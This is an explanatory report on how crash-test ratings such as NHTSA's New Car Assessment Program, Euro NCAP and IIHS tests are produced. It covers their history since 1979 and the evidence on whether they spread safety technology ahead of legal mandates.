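# Crash-test ratings and the spread of car safety technology without mandates

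## How a crash test becomes a rating, and how a rating differs from a law

Crash-test ratings are public scores for how well a new car protects people in a collision. A testing body buys a car, crashes it under fixed conditions with instrumented dummies inside, and converts the readings into a grade, usually a number of stars. The US government released the first such results for cars of model year 1979. Insurers, motoring clubs and other governments followed, and programmes now run in Europe, Japan, Australia, Korea, China and elsewhere. All are meant to help buyers compare cars and to give manufacturers a commercial reason to build safer ones.

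No law requires a manufacturer to earn a good crash-test rating. Yet side airbags, electronic stability control (ESC, which brakes individual wheels and cuts engine power to stop a skid) and automatic emergency braking all reached a large share of new American cars before the government required them. Ratings are one of several possible reasons, and separating them requires knowing how a rating is produced and whom it might influence.

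### Minimum standards, and comparisons above them

A mandate is a legal requirement that every new car must meet before it can be sold, and a car either passes or fails. In the United States, the mandates on vehicle performance are called Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes them. Manufacturers certify their own cars. NHTSA then tests a limited number, and a failure exposes the manufacturer to civil penalties, a recall and lawsuits, according to *Vehicle Safety* (2005), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. In the European Union, a new model needs type approval before it can be sold. The manufacturer submits the model to a national authority, which oversees the tests and issues an approval that the other EU countries recognise.

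Crash-test ratings have no pass mark. A one-star car can still be sold if it meets the federal standards, and its stars only show how it compares with its competitors. To make the differences between cars visible, NHTSA took the frontal crash test from FMVSS 208, its standard on occupant protection, and ran it at 35 mph instead of 30. Because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, the rating test involves about 36 per cent more energy. *Frontal New Car Assessment Program* (2005), an NHTSA notice in the Federal Register, describes a later amendment that raised the legal test for a belted, average-sized male dummy to the same 35 mph, with a phase-in from September 2007 to September 2011. A rating test that goes beyond the law may therefore only match it years later.

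The National Academies study *Shopping for Safety* (1996) treats information as a complement to regulation that lets buyers act on their own attitude to risk above the legal minimum. NHTSA's *The New Car Assessment Program Suggested Approaches for Future Program Enhancements* (2007) adds a more practical reason for a government to publish a score instead of imposing a rule: some safety benefits are evident even though a regulation may not be the best way to get them.

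In 1994 NHTSA dropped its plan for a minimum standard for rollover stability, because a threshold strict enough to affect ordinary cars would have forced a redesign of nearly all sport utility vehicles, vans and pickups. It proposed a comparative label instead. According to the National Academies, safety groups fought the label because they saw it as a substitute for the standard they wanted. Their objection is fair, since a rating can replace a law as well as precede one.

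### Who pays, and who chooses the cars

In the United States, NHTSA sets safety standards under a 1966 Act and runs the ratings, which it calls the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), under a 1972 Act that ordered the government to give consumers comparative information on how well cars protect their occupants. Taxpayers fund the ratings. GAO found that in fiscal year 2004, a budget of $7.7 million covered 85 crash tests and 36 rollover tests. NHTSA picks models with high expected sales, a structural redesign or improved safety equipment, and buys the base version of each from a dealership. This matters for the spread of technology because an airbag that costs extra is absent from the test car and cannot raise its score. A manufacturer that wants credit for the airbag has to make it standard on every version of the model.

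The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is a US nonprofit funded by car insurers. It has studied vehicle safety since 1969 and began rating cars in frontal crashes in 1995. IIHS chooses which cars to test and buys them from dealers, aiming to cover a range of manufacturers and the largest shares of sales. In its original frontal test, the car hits a crushable barrier at about 40 mph with only 40 per cent of its width. This offset crash puts the load on a smaller part of the structure than the government's full-width test, which mostly tests the belts and airbags, and so shows whether the passenger compartment holds its shape.

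Euro NCAP, the European programme, has operated since 1997 with the backing of governments, motoring clubs, consumer groups and insurers. It selects new and popular models to test, mostly recent releases. Euro NCAP says a full assessment uses at least six cars, destroys four of them and costs several hundred thousand euros. It generally sets stricter requirements than the law does and tightens them every three years, but it cannot keep a car off the market.

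Governments and insurers pay for crash tests and ratings for an economic reason. A published crash result is a public good, meaning that everyone can use it, including people who paid nothing. A private tester can therefore recover only part of what the information is worth to buyers, and the National Academies conclude that the market alone supplies too little of it. Manufacturers crash-test their own cars but don't publish the results, and buyers would have reason to doubt a comparison paid for by one of the competing manufacturers.

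### From the barrier to the stars

The original US frontal rating is the simplest example of the method. Technicians belt two dummies into the front seats, each the size of an average man (about 5 feet 9 inches and 170 pounds). A cable tows the car along a track at 35 mph into a rigid barrier, so that the whole front end strikes at once. For the people inside, this is like a head-on collision with an identical car coming the other way at the same speed. The result therefore applies only to collisions with cars of similar weight, within 250 pounds. A five-star small car is not as safe as a five-star large one, because the lighter car is at a disadvantage in a collision. When one car is twice as heavy as the other, the driver of the lighter car is about 12 times as likely to die, according to crash data that the National Academies cite.

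Sensors record the forces on each dummy's head, neck, chest, pelvis, legs and feet. The original rating used two of these measurements. One is the chest's peak deceleration, in multiples of gravity (g), leaving out spikes shorter than three thousandths of a second. The other is the head injury criterion (HIC), which combines the strength of a blow with its duration:

HIC = the largest value of (t₂ − t₁) × (average head acceleration between t₁ and t₂)^2.5

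Here acceleration is in g, time is in seconds, and the interval is at most 0.036 seconds. The exponent gives the strength of a blow far more weight than its duration, so doubling the acceleration multiplies the HIC by almost six. A steady 60 g over the full interval produces a HIC of about 1,000, which was the legal limit in FMVSS 208. The chest limit was 60 g.

Next comes the step from a dummy to a person. Researchers applied known forces to cadavers, studied injuries from real crashes, and graded the harm on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (currently untreatable). They then fitted curves that link each sensor reading to the probability of an injury of grade 4 or worse. GAO prints the two curves as graphs in an appendix. The formulas behind them are:

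P(head) = 1 / (1 + e^(5.02 − 0.00351 × HIC))

P(chest) = 1 / (1 + e^(5.55 − 0.0693 × chest g))

The same appendix gives the equation that joins them:

P(combined) = P(head) + P(chest) − P(head) × P(chest)

This is the ordinary rule for the chance that at least one of two independent events happens. NHTSA combined the two because people with several injuries die more often. The combined figure then falls into one of five bands:

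| Stars | Combined chance of severe head or chest injury |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10% or less |
| 4 | 11% to 20% |
| 3 | 21% to 35% |
| 2 | 36% to 45% |
| 1 | 46% or more |

If a car's driver dummy records a HIC of 500 and a chest deceleration of 45 g, the head formula gives 1 / (1 + e^3.265), or 3.7 per cent, and the chest formula gives 1 / (1 + e^2.43), or 8.1 per cent. Their sum minus their product is 11.5 per cent, so the driver's seat earns four stars. To reach five stars with the same head reading, the manufacturer would have to reduce the chest deceleration to a little under 42 g, perhaps with a softer airbag or a belt that gives way slightly under load. The front passenger's seat gets a separate rating from its own dummy.

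Real cars did better than that by the mid-2000s. In NHTSA's test of the 2005 Ford Mustang, the driver dummy recorded a HIC of 325 and 37 g, and the passenger dummy 367 and 40 g. The equations turn these readings into injury risks of about 7 and 8 per cent, which earned each seat five stars. Readings at the legal limits of 1,000 and 60 g give a risk of 34 per cent, at the bottom of the three-star band. This fits GAO's observation that the line between two and three stars lay roughly at the legal threshold, though the law at that time applied the threshold to a slower crash. NHTSA has since changed the scale to include neck and leg injuries, and now gives four stars only for a risk between 10 and 15 per cent.

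Star ratings are less precise than they look, because crash-test results can vary even between cars of the same model. NHTSA normally tests one car of each model. In 1982 it worked with the industry to repeat the 35 mph test 12 times on the Chevrolet Citation, at three facilities. Head readings ranged from 500 to almost 1,000 and chest readings from 36 to 47 g, according to the National Academies report *Shopping for Safety*. Under the star scale introduced later, a car with the lowest of these readings would have earned five stars, and a car with the highest would have earned three. Dummies and test methods have improved since 1982, but when the committee wrote its report, nobody had repeated the exercise to measure how much the variation had changed. A one-star difference between two cars of that period may have meant little, and a manufacturer that wanted to be sure of five stars had to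 aim for readings well below the five-star limit.

### How a star could change a design

NHTSA's theory is that buyers see the stars and prefer safer cars, and that manufacturers respond. Each step can fail. Buyers were unlikely to see the rating at the dealership before September 2007, when manufacturers had to start printing the stars on the price label. Buyers also have to care about safety. One member of an NHTSA focus group did not plan to make it a prime concern, because federal law already required certain features, and said "I trust those features". Market surveys that the National Academies reviewed suggest that most buyers first settle on a type of car and a budget, then use safety to narrow the choice among the remaining models. That may still be enough to influence manufacturers, since they compete hardest between similar models.

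Fleet buyers are fewer than private buyers but can be much stricter. Euro NCAP advises companies to buy only five-star cars whose rating is no more than three years old. An employer or leasing firm that adopts such a rule excludes every four-star model, whatever its drivers prefer. For a manufacturer that sells many cars to companies, going from four stars to five can therefore be worth more than gaining any other star.

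Lower insurance premiums for cars that did well in crash tests were a weak incentive in the United States, at least in the 1990s. State regulators controlled premiums, which had little to do with a model's crash performance. In most states, a car insurer's largest injury costs came from people outside the insured car, such as pedestrians and the occupants of other vehicles, and a stronger passenger compartment does not reduce those claims. Insurers have probably had more influence through the tests they finance at IIHS than through the premiums they charge.

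Publicity can work even if none of these buyers looks up a score. Manufacturers advertise good results, and a bad crash makes memorable television. IIHS launched its frontal tests with a report on the NBC programme *Dateline*. Engineers and executives also dislike finishing last. Manufacturers' own comments in the Federal Register provide some evidence that they design cars to earn stars. When NHTSA considered halving the five-star limit to a 5 per cent risk, DaimlerChrysler warned that belts and airbags would become more aggressive, while Honda warned that they might become too soft to protect people in faster crashes. Both companies assumed that cars would change to meet the new limit.

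Finally, a rating can lead manufacturers to improve their cars because they fear a later law. A rating test gives regulators a working procedure and shows which manufacturers can already pass it. A company may then improve its cars early, to avoid a rushed redesign or to weaken the case for a rule. A rating can also speed up compliance with a rule that already exists. NHTSA's *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* (2008) added a test in which the car strikes a pole sideways, years before the matching mandate took full effect, to get manufacturers to comply sooner. Both the rating and the coming mandate contributed to any early improvement on that test, and sales figures alone cannot show how much each contributed.

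### Why early adoption does not prove that ratings worked

Suppose 70 per cent of new cars have a technology on the day a mandate for it takes effect. This share, called the fitment rate, shows that most manufacturers adopted the technology before they had to, but not why they did.

The technology may have been spreading anyway. New equipment tends to appear first on expensive models and then spread to cheaper ones, slowly at first and then fast. A rating introduced partway through this process will seem to have caused the faster growth that follows. Judging the rating's effect requires knowing the fitment rate in the years before the rating covered the technology, and whether it rose faster afterwards.

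Manufacturers also adopt technology because they expect a mandate, which is known as the anticipation effect. A car takes years to develop and stays in production for several more, so a company that foresees a rule has to design for it well in advance. American regulators give plenty of warning through published proposals, comment periods and phase-ins. A rule can therefore affect designs from the time manufacturers first have good reason to expect it, which can be long before the compliance date. This makes it hard to isolate the effect of the early US ratings. Frontal scores improved from the start of the programme, but in 1984 the Department of Transportation ordered automatic belts or airbags in new cars, with a phase-in from model year 1987, so the National Academies give the ratings only part of the credit. The largest gains came in the first years, before the phase-in, which suggests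 that the ratings mattered. But the dispute over automatic restraints was already long and bitter by 1984, so the order can't have surprised any manufacturer.

A voluntary commitment is a public pledge by manufacturers to fit a technology by a set date, with no legal penalty for failing. It can speed up adoption, or it can just set a date for something the companies had already planned. Its effect is often hard to separate from those of the other causes, because companies may sign to head off a rule, and a rating body may have helped arrange the pledge. It helps somewhat to compare companies that signed with those that did not, before and after the signing date.

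Taxes and falling costs can also spread a technology by changing its price. If a government cuts the duty on airbags, or taxes cars that have them less, more cars will have airbags whether or not a rating rewards them. Electronic parts get cheaper as production grows, and some new systems reuse hardware the car already has, as ESC does with the sensors and valves of antilock brakes. If a technology spreads just as quickly in countries where no rating rewards it, cost is the more likely explanation. Fleet buyers may or may not be responding to ratings. A company that insists on five stars is, but one that insists on ESC because of its own accident records might have done so without a rating.

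Regulators' own figures need care for the same reason. Before issuing a rule, an agency estimates the fitment rate it expects without the rule, called the baseline, and credits the rule only with fitment above that rate. The baseline is useful because it shows how much adoption the agency does not attribute to its mandate. But it combines the effects of ratings, pledges, cheaper parts and ordinary competition in a single number, and if manufacturers have already begun to prepare for the rule, it also includes some of the rule's own effect.

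Counting only voluntary adoption can also understate the effect of ratings. If ratings bring a technology into most new cars, a mandate becomes cheaper to impose and harder for the industry to oppose, so it may come years earlier. The remaining cars then get the technology because of the law, but the ratings contributed too.

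## The US government's ratings since 1979

The American ratings began because NHTSA could not tighten its airbag mandate. The government had issued the rule in July 1977, after ten years of dispute, with a crash test at 30 mph. Joan Claybrook, who ran NHTSA under President Carter, wanted a faster test, but reopening the rule so soon was politically impossible. In a 2019 speech published by NRSPP, an Australian road safety programme, she described how NHTSA turned to ratings instead.

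### The launch and *The Car Book*

Two of Claybrook's staff, Jim Hackney and Ken Digges, suggested crashing cars at 35 mph and publishing the results, which required no new standard. She says Pete Estes, the president of General Motors, unknowingly persuaded her to go ahead when he told her in the spring of 1978 that GM checked its cars against the 30 mph standards at only 31 mph. Claybrook had assumed that manufacturers tested 4 or 5 mph above the minimum, so that a car built slightly worse than the test car would still pass.

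NHTSA had no money for the programme in 1979, so it used part of its budget for enforcing standards. It ran all its compliance crash tests at 35 mph. If a car stayed within the legal limits at that speed, the one test showed that the model complied and gave NHTSA a result to publish. If the car exceeded them, NHTSA crashed a second one at 30 mph to find out whether the model was legal.

In the first results, small Japanese cars, which were selling well because they used little fuel, did worse than small American ones. At a safety conference in Paris in 1978, Claybrook invited the Japanese manufacturers to lunch and warned them that NHTSA would publish the results by make and model. She recalls that they asked about the date. When NHTSA presented the results in Washington in the spring of 1979, the Japanese companies had statements ready about how they were improving their cars.

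In the Motherboard article *The US Invented Life-Saving Car Safety Ratings. Now They're Useless* (2021), Claybrook said that NHTSA received about 200,000 letters a year asking for safety information, but its engineers wrote long reports full of jargon. She gave the job of translating them for car buyers to Jack Gillis, a young employee in the fuel economy office who had a marketing degree. In the summer of 1980 Gillis visited the car companies, and a vice president at Ford told him that safety did not sell because people said they cared about it but then ignored it in the showroom. After running his own focus groups, Gillis agreed that people ignored safety, but concluded that they did so because they believed that the government kept unsafe cars off the market and that all cars were equally safe, a belief that published results could correct.

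*The Car Book*, a 68-page booklet, listed the results by make and model, and most of the cars failed. Claybrook offered it free on Phil Donahue's television show, and by her count 450,000 viewers asked for a copy. Leaders of the American car industry complained to the Secretary of Transportation. Claybrook says that when he demanded an explanation, she replied that NHTSA routinely released crash data and that his own office had approved the press release.

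After Ronald Reagan was elected in November 1980, Raymond Peck, the new head of NHTSA, stopped publishing the booklet, even though Gillis proposed charging two dollars a copy to cover the cost. But the tests continued, and the results remained public documents. In Claybrook's view, Peck was afraid to stop the tests because they had become so popular. Gillis collected the results on nights and weekends, left NHTSA, and published the next edition with the Center for Auto Safety, a nonprofit.

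Claybrook's recollection is the only source for the Estes remark, the lunch in Paris and the meeting with the Secretary. She was speaking forty years later, to an audience that was honouring her, and her speech contains slips, such as putting the start of Euro NCAP 27 years after the American programme, when the gap was 18. Other sources confirm the outline of her account. The National Academies report that the first published results covered selected cars of model year 1979, and Gillis confirms the story of the booklet. In the Consumer Federation of America's *Celebrating the 40th Anniversary of NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program* (2019), Gillis also recalls that the Japanese companies redesigned their cars, while the American ones spent millions attacking a programme in which their own cars did best. However, Gillis worked for Claybrook and gives no source for the spending figure.

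### What happened to the cars

In the first 13 tests in 1979, the passenger compartment of most cars buckled badly. The steering wheel moved back towards the driver dummy, whose head often hit it. More than half of the dummy readings exceeded the limits that FMVSS 208 set for a slower crash.

The National Academies cite the range of head readings that GAO found in two model years. The formula for head injury given earlier turns these readings into the chance of a severe injury:

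| Model year | Best HIC | Chance of severe head injury | Worst HIC | Chance of severe head injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 521 | 4% | 4,513 | nearly 100% |
| 1993 | 273 | 2% | 1,459 | 53% |

The best and worst results each come from a single crash, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern. The best car of 1979 had little room to improve, so most of the improvement came from the worst cars, where a published comparison embarrasses manufacturers most. By the mid-1990s, most passenger cars could meet the legal limits in a 35 mph crash.

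The early improvement came mainly from better structures and belts. Among small and midsize cars from five manufacturers, the driver's average head reading fell by about 40 per cent between models from around 1980 and those from around 1990, the front passenger's by 68 per cent, and the driver's chest reading by 18 per cent. Engineers redesigned the front of the car to crumple ahead of the firewall, the panel between the engine and the passengers. The crash pushed the firewall back by an average of 235 mm in the 1980 group and 17 mm in cars from around 2020.

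The largest gains came in the early 1980s, when the main rival explanation, the mandate for automatic belts or airbags, was least plausible. NHTSA under Peck rescinded that mandate in 1981, and the Supreme Court overturned the decision in 1983. Manufacturers may have expected the mandate to return, but they had less reason to hurry.

The record of light trucks (pickups, vans and sport utility vehicles) suggests that publicity alone was not enough. The ratings covered them from model year 1983, but the crash standards applied to them later than to cars. Light trucks improved more slowly than cars, and in the mid-1990s their scores were still worse and more widely spread. NHTSA's researchers, and the National Academies after them, attribute this lag to the late standards. Another possible reason is that truck buyers cared less about safety. In a 1994 survey, buyers of pickups and sport utility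 vehicles gave safety features a lower rating than car buyers did.

### Whether buyers used the results

Gillis and Claybrook both say that the industry changed because buyers rewarded good scores. Motherboard's article also says that buyers moved towards better-scoring cars within a class and that bad scores hurt sales, but it gives no sales figures. The requests for *The Car Book* show that many people wanted the information when a television host offered it free, but not which cars they bought.

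Surveys collected by the National Academies show that car buyers became more interested in safety. General Motors asked new owners why they had chosen their car over their second choice. Safety features ranked 25th among 38 possible reasons in 1987, and safety ranked 6th in 1994. In surveys by J.D. Power, a market research firm, prospective buyers ranked safety in an accident fifth in importance in the early 1980s and third in 1993, still behind price and dependability.

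People could care about safety without knowing about the ratings, though. When NHTSA held focus groups in the early 1990s, almost nobody had heard of the New Car Assessment Program, and few participants mentioned crash tests at all. When asked what safety information they wanted, they talked about equipment such as airbags and antilock brakes. NHTSA opened a telephone hotline in 1994 and received about 35,000 requests for crash results that year, in a market of about 15 million new vehicles. Far more people must have seen the scores in *Consumer Reports*, which had nearly 5 million subscribers, or in car advertisements. But manufacturers don't advertise poor scores, such as two stars.

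In 40 group interviews held in four parts of the country in 1985, car buyers who said they would use crash results mostly wanted them to rule out the worst performers among the few cars they were already considering. A very bad score would therefore hurt a car's chances of being bought much more than a very good score would help them, which is consistent with the improvement of the worst cars after 1979.

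None of this evidence measures sales. To test that, a study would need to track a model's market share before and after its score came out and compare it with the shares of similar cars, since price cuts and redesigns also affect sales. Without such a comparison, the evidence is stronger for an effect on manufacturers than on buyers. Manufacturers redesigned cars, fought the programme in public and later advertised its star ratings, at a time when few buyers could have named it. They may have overestimated how many buyers followed the ratings, cared about a small group of well-informed buyers, or disliked the publicity.

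### Whether better scores meant fewer deaths

Death rates by model are a poor check on a crash test because they depend heavily on who drives the car and how. Sports cars, for instance, handle and brake well but have some of the highest death rates. In 1994 Charles Kahane of NHTSA avoided much of this problem by studying head-on collisions. Both cars in a head-on collision are in the same crash, so a model that attracts reckless drivers does not look worse merely because it crashes faster or more often. From federal records of fatal crashes between 1978 and 1992, he selected 396 collisions that resembled the test and involved belted drivers, then adjusted for the drivers' age and sex and the weight of the cars.

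According to the National Academies, Kahane found that in a collision between cars of about equal weight, the driver of a car with a good score was 15 to 25 per cent less likely to die than the driver of a car with a poor one. But cars with exceptional scores had no statistically significant safety advantage over cars with average scores. In 1995, GAO sorted the tested models by score and found that the worst fifth had significantly higher death rates than the rest. Both studies suggest that the test was much better at identifying dangerous cars than at ranking good ones.

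Kahane and his colleagues also found that a belted driver's risk of dying in a head-on collision fell by 20 to 25 per cent between model years 1979 and 1991. The largest decreases came in the early 1980s, when test scores were also improving fastest. This makes it unlikely that manufacturers had learned to raise their scores without making cars safer in real crashes.

Some studies found little or no link between test results and deaths or injuries on the road. In 1983 Ernie Grush of Ford and two colleagues, Marsh and South, compared the first three years of test results with death rates for belted people in frontal crashes. Models that met the legal head limit in the 35 mph test had 207 driver deaths per million registered cars a year, compared with 217 for models that exceeded it. Their method was weaker than Kahane's because it compared whole models, so differences between their owners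 could affect the results, and the rates within each group varied more than fourfold. Nirula and colleagues (2004) used detailed federal crash investigations from 1994 to 1998 and concluded that the head and chest readings were poor predictors of head and chest injuries. By then, however, the scores had moved much closer together, and even a valid test will seem to predict little when the cars in a sample hardly differ.

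A more serious limit is that few crashes resemble the test. By the National Academies' figures, only about 1 per cent of the vehicles in harmful frontal crashes in the early 1990s had hit something squarely with the whole front end, while about 21 per cent were in offset crashes. A stronger compartment and a better belt help in many kinds of collision, so the benefit surely extends beyond that 1 per cent, but Kahane's 15 to 25 per cent does not apply to frontal crashes in general, let alone all road deaths.

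The scores could also mislead buyers about individual models. The 1995 Ford Escort earned four stars for both front seats, but the Escort's driver death rate was about 50 per cent above the average for its class. The death rate came from 1990–1993 models without airbags and the stars from a model with two, which a buyer comparing the two publications had no way of knowing. The Escort's drivers may also have differed from other small-car drivers.

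### Rollover stars and the window sticker

The programme added no new kind of test in its first 14 years. NHTSA introduced star ratings for model year 1994, after Congress asked for results that ordinary people could understand, and added a side-impact rating a few years later. The ratings still did not cover rollovers, which caused about 30 per cent of occupant deaths in 2003.

NHTSA's first rollover ratings, in 2000, came from measurements of the parked vehicle. The static stability factor shows how top-heavy it is:

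Static stability factor = track width / (2 × height of the centre of gravity)

A vehicle's static stability factor is half its track width, the distance between the left and right wheels, divided by the height of its centre of gravity. When a vehicle slides sideways, a higher centre of gravity makes it easier to tip and a wider track makes it harder. A perfectly rigid vehicle would tip when its sideways acceleration, in g, exceeded the factor. A car with a track of 1.5 metres and a centre of gravity 0.55 metres above the road has a factor of 1.36, while a sport utility vehicle with the same track and a centre of gravity at 0.70 metres has a factor of 1.07. NHTSA used crash records to estimate how the chance of rolling over in a single-vehicle crash rises as the factor falls. It assigned stars according to that chance, from five stars for 10 per cent or less to one star for more than 40 per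 cent.

Hundreds of people died in crashes in which Ford Explorers rolled over after their Firestone tyres failed. In 2000 Congress responded with the TREAD Act, which ordered NHTSA to add a driving test to its rollover measurement. In the test, a machine steers the moving vehicle sharply one way and then the other, while sensors detect whether the wheels leave the ground. In 2005 GAO compared the American programme with those of Europe, Japan, Australia and the insurers, and found that only the American one had a rollover test.

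In the speech that NRSPP published, Claybrook says that rollovers killed about 10,000 Americans a year when Congress acted. She credits the new rating with cutting those deaths by almost a third within ten years, because manufacturers "got the message". All American road deaths fell by about a fifth in that decade, so part of the decline in rollover deaths had causes that weren't specific to rollovers. Electronic stability control also spread quickly in those years, only partly because of the rollover ratings.

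Safety groups had feared in the 1990s that the rollover rating would take the place of a standard, but in 2005 Congress ordered NHTSA to write standards for preventing rollovers and protecting people in them. The same law required manufacturers to print the star ratings on the window price sticker of every new car. Mike DeWine, a Republican senator from Ohio, added the sticker provision, which Claybrook says consumer groups had asked for.

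The sticker reached buyers who would never have called a hotline. In the mid-1990s, the only comparative safety information that dealers were required to offer was a booklet on collision repair costs, which contained little information about injuries. The National Academies recommended a separate safety label in 1996 but warned that people need the information well before they reach the dealer. One survey from the 1980s suggests that a sticker can still influence the choice. Nearly four fifths of new-car buyers had made some decision before their first visit to a showroom, but only 28 per cent had settled on a particular make. However, each sticker describes only one car, so buyers have to compare cars from memory, which is hardest when the differences are small.

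### Saturation

The differences between cars' scores were already shrinking when the government introduced star ratings. In model year 1995, most cars earned three to five stars in the frontal test. Ten years later, GAO concluded that scores had risen so far that buyers could see few differences, and that the programme gave manufacturers little incentive to improve further. This is saturation, where nearly every product earns a top rating. GAO also noted that larger pickups, minivans and sport utility vehicles had multiplied since 1979. Frontal ratings are comparable only between vehicles of similar weight, so they do not show how well a small car would protect its driver in a collision with one of these larger vehicles.

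The National Academies foresaw in 1996 that cars might become too similar for a rating to separate them, and observed that the programme would then have achieved one of its main purposes. But once all manufacturers earn the top rating, the rating gives them no further reason to improve. Someone has to make the test harder, which takes years in a government programme.

NHTSA did so once, for model year 2011. Along with the stricter star bands and the pole test, it introduced an overall score and a front-passenger dummy the size of a small woman, and it began recommending electronic aids such as stability control. By model year 2020, high ratings were common again. According to Motherboard's article, 73 per cent of the 353 cars that NHTSA had crash-tested for that year had five stars. The rest had four, except for one van, the Ford Transit.

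Gillis calls the result "starflation". *The Car Book* now uses the same crash data to grade cars from 1 to 10, which shows differences between cars with the same star rating. Those differences may not be meaningful, since a finer scale also magnifies chance variation from one crash to the next. Claybrook told Motherboard that cars still differ but that the test is too easy to show it. In the Consumer Federation of America statement, Gillis calls for a faster crash.

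Another criticism, which leads to the opposite remedy, is that the frontal test achieved nearly all its benefit by about 2000, and that manufacturers have since merely tuned belts and airbags to a single crash. In small and midsize cars, the driver's chest reading has barely changed since 1990, and the head reading has not changed significantly since 2000, even though cars gained belts that tighten on impact and airbags for the knees. Most people are hurt in slower crashes. Among belted occupants in American frontal crashes from 1994 to 2015, 46 per cent of severe injuries happened when the car's speed changed by less than 25 mph, and only 8.6 per cent when it changed by 35 to 40 mph, the range that includes the test. A front end stiff enough to protect the compartment at 35 mph stops the car more abruptly at 20, and a belt firm enough for a violent crash may break an older person's ribs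 in a mild one.

Crash records give this argument some support. In crashes at 35 to 40 mph, 14.1 per cent of belted people were severely injured in records from 1988 to 1991, compared with 7.3 per cent in those from 1994 to 2015. At 20 to 30 mph, however, the risk of severe injury was about two and a half times as high in the later records. Compared with what the earlier risks would have produced, the later crashes led to about 9,100 fewer severe injuries at high speed and about 9,000 more at low speed, so the two changes almost cancel out.

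The evidence for this near-perfect balance is weaker than it looks. The calculation relies on an assumption that the risk rose as much below 20 mph as it did at 20 to 30 mph, and about half of the supposed extra injuries come from those slower crashes. The wider claim that frontal crashes are no less dangerous in new cars than in old ones depends on noisy data. A belted driver's risk of serious injury was 1.66 per cent in cars built before 1990 and 1.39 per cent in cars from 2010 onwards, each with a standard error of more than 0.3 percentage points. Those figures are compatible with either no improvement or a halving of the risk.

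Kahane's findings are evidence that the test made a difference, but they cover only cars built before 1992, so they cannot show whether a fifth star earned in 2020 saved anyone. The fall in risk at high speed suggests that the redesigns worked in the crashes they were meant for. The case for a faster test is weak, because it would push designs further towards protection in the rarest crashes. Adding slower crashes to the test, or dummies that represent frail people, would give manufacturers a reason to protect the larger number of people who are hurt at ordinary speeds.

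### The long-delayed upgrade

NHTSA first asked for comments on an overhaul in 2013. In December 2015 it published a plan to add tests similar to Euro NCAP's, including tests of pedestrian protection, starting in 2018. It received more than 300 comments, including many requests for better evidence that the changes would help. President Trump's first administration did not carry out the plan. The programme had eight full-time staff, according to Motherboard's article, and its budget fell from about $10 million a year in President Obama's second term to $8 million in 2020.

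NHTSA follows a slow procedure of public notices and comments when it changes the ratings, and one president can abandon what another began. Congress has more often sped up changes than slowed them. It asked for the simpler format that became the stars, ordered the rollover driving test and the window sticker, and passed the 2021 infrastructure act, to which the latest upgrade responds. Michiel van Ratingen, the head of Euro NCAP, told the trade publication WardsAuto that NHTSA is "hamstrung" because it is a government regulator whose decisions must go through a divided Congress. His point about NHTSA being a government regulator fits this history better than his point about Congress.

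That upgrade came in two decisions at the end of 2024. One added an assessment of how well the front of a car protects a pedestrian it hits. The other, the Department of Transportation's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice*, added four driver-assistance systems: a warning about vehicles in the blind spot, a system that intervenes if the driver steers towards one, lane-keeping assistance, and automatic braking for pedestrians. It also tightened the existing tests of automatic emergency braking and set out a plan for further changes from 2024 to 2033. The new assessments were to begin with model year 2026.

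In April 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents manufacturers and suppliers, asked for at least a year's delay. It complained that NHTSA had not yet published the procedure for the pedestrian tests, and that manufacturers had less than a year to redesign cars and buy equipment. It also objected to grading the new assessments pass or fail instead of with stars, arguing that this hides differences between cars and removes the incentive to make small improvements.

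NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) granted a delay to model year 2027. NHTSA accepted that companies could not design for a test whose procedure they had not seen. It rejected the idea that most cars should pass at first, because a consumer rating is meant to set a higher standard than the legal minimum. Manufacturers that had already prepared could still get credit for the new driver-assistance systems on 2026 models, but not for pedestrian protection.

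NHTSA also defended the pass mark with figures from earlier technologies. When it began recommending forward collision warning in 2011, about 6 per cent of vehicles had a system that met its criteria, and by 2023 the share was 92 per cent. For automatic braking before an imminent crash, the share rose from under 5 per cent in 2017 to over 80 per cent of 2023 models. The pass mark did not prevent rapid adoption, but these figures don't show that it caused it, because sensors also became cheaper, the insurers' ratings rewarded similar systems, and manufacturers had made a voluntary commitment on automatic braking.

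The first pedestrian results came out on 18 September 2026. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*, 102 models from 10 manufacturers met the criteria. Laboratories fire child-sized and adult-sized dummy heads at the bonnet and windscreen, and dummy legs at the bumper and the front edge of the bonnet. The announcement doesn't include the number of models that failed. Manufacturers declare their own passing results to receive credit, and a car's page on NHTSA's website can also read "not submitted", so a company can avoid a visible failure by not submitting results, which it could not do in 1979.

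The new driver-assistance assessments also apply to 2027 models, so the upgrade has finally started. On 28 May 2026 NHTSA proposed adding automatic reversing brakes that detect pedestrians, and it later extended the comment period to 26 August at the Alliance's request (NHTSA 2026). In August it proposed a revised plan for 2026 to 2035, which would postpone a rating comparing cars' crash-avoidance technology by another year, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests*. Comments on the plan closed on 16 October. The National Consumers League had already called the five-star rating a "mere participation trophy", and the crash tests behind it have changed little since 2011.

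## Insurers' frontal tests and headlight ratings in the United States

The insurers' institute, IIHS, has introduced three tests that went beyond US legal requirements: an offset frontal crash in 1995, a narrower "small overlap" crash in 2012, and on-road headlight ratings in 2016. Cars improved on all three, and no US mandate followed any of them. Manufacturers therefore had less reason than usual to make improvements in anticipation of a law, so the effect of the ratings is easier to isolate. The offset test is the least clear case because NHTSA considered a similar mandate for nine years before dropping it.

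### The insurers, the grades and the award

Three insurance associations founded IIHS in 1959 to support other organisations' safety work. A decade later William Haddon, who had been the first federal highway safety chief, turned it into a research body. It opened its own crash laboratory in Virginia in 1992. More than 100 insurers now fund it, and they account for 94 per cent of private car liability premiums in the United States, according to IIHS's *Membership*. Members get data on insurance losses and software that identifies a car's model from its serial number.

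Safer cars should mean fewer and smaller claims, but a single insurer would have little reason to pay for crash tests by itself, because its competitors could use the results for free. IIHS largely avoids this problem by charging each member in proportion to its premiums, so a company with a tenth of the business pays about a tenth of the budget. This funding makes IIHS independent of car manufacturers, but IIHS is still not a neutral judge of its own tests, and its staff carried out the main studies that link its ratings to crashes and deaths.

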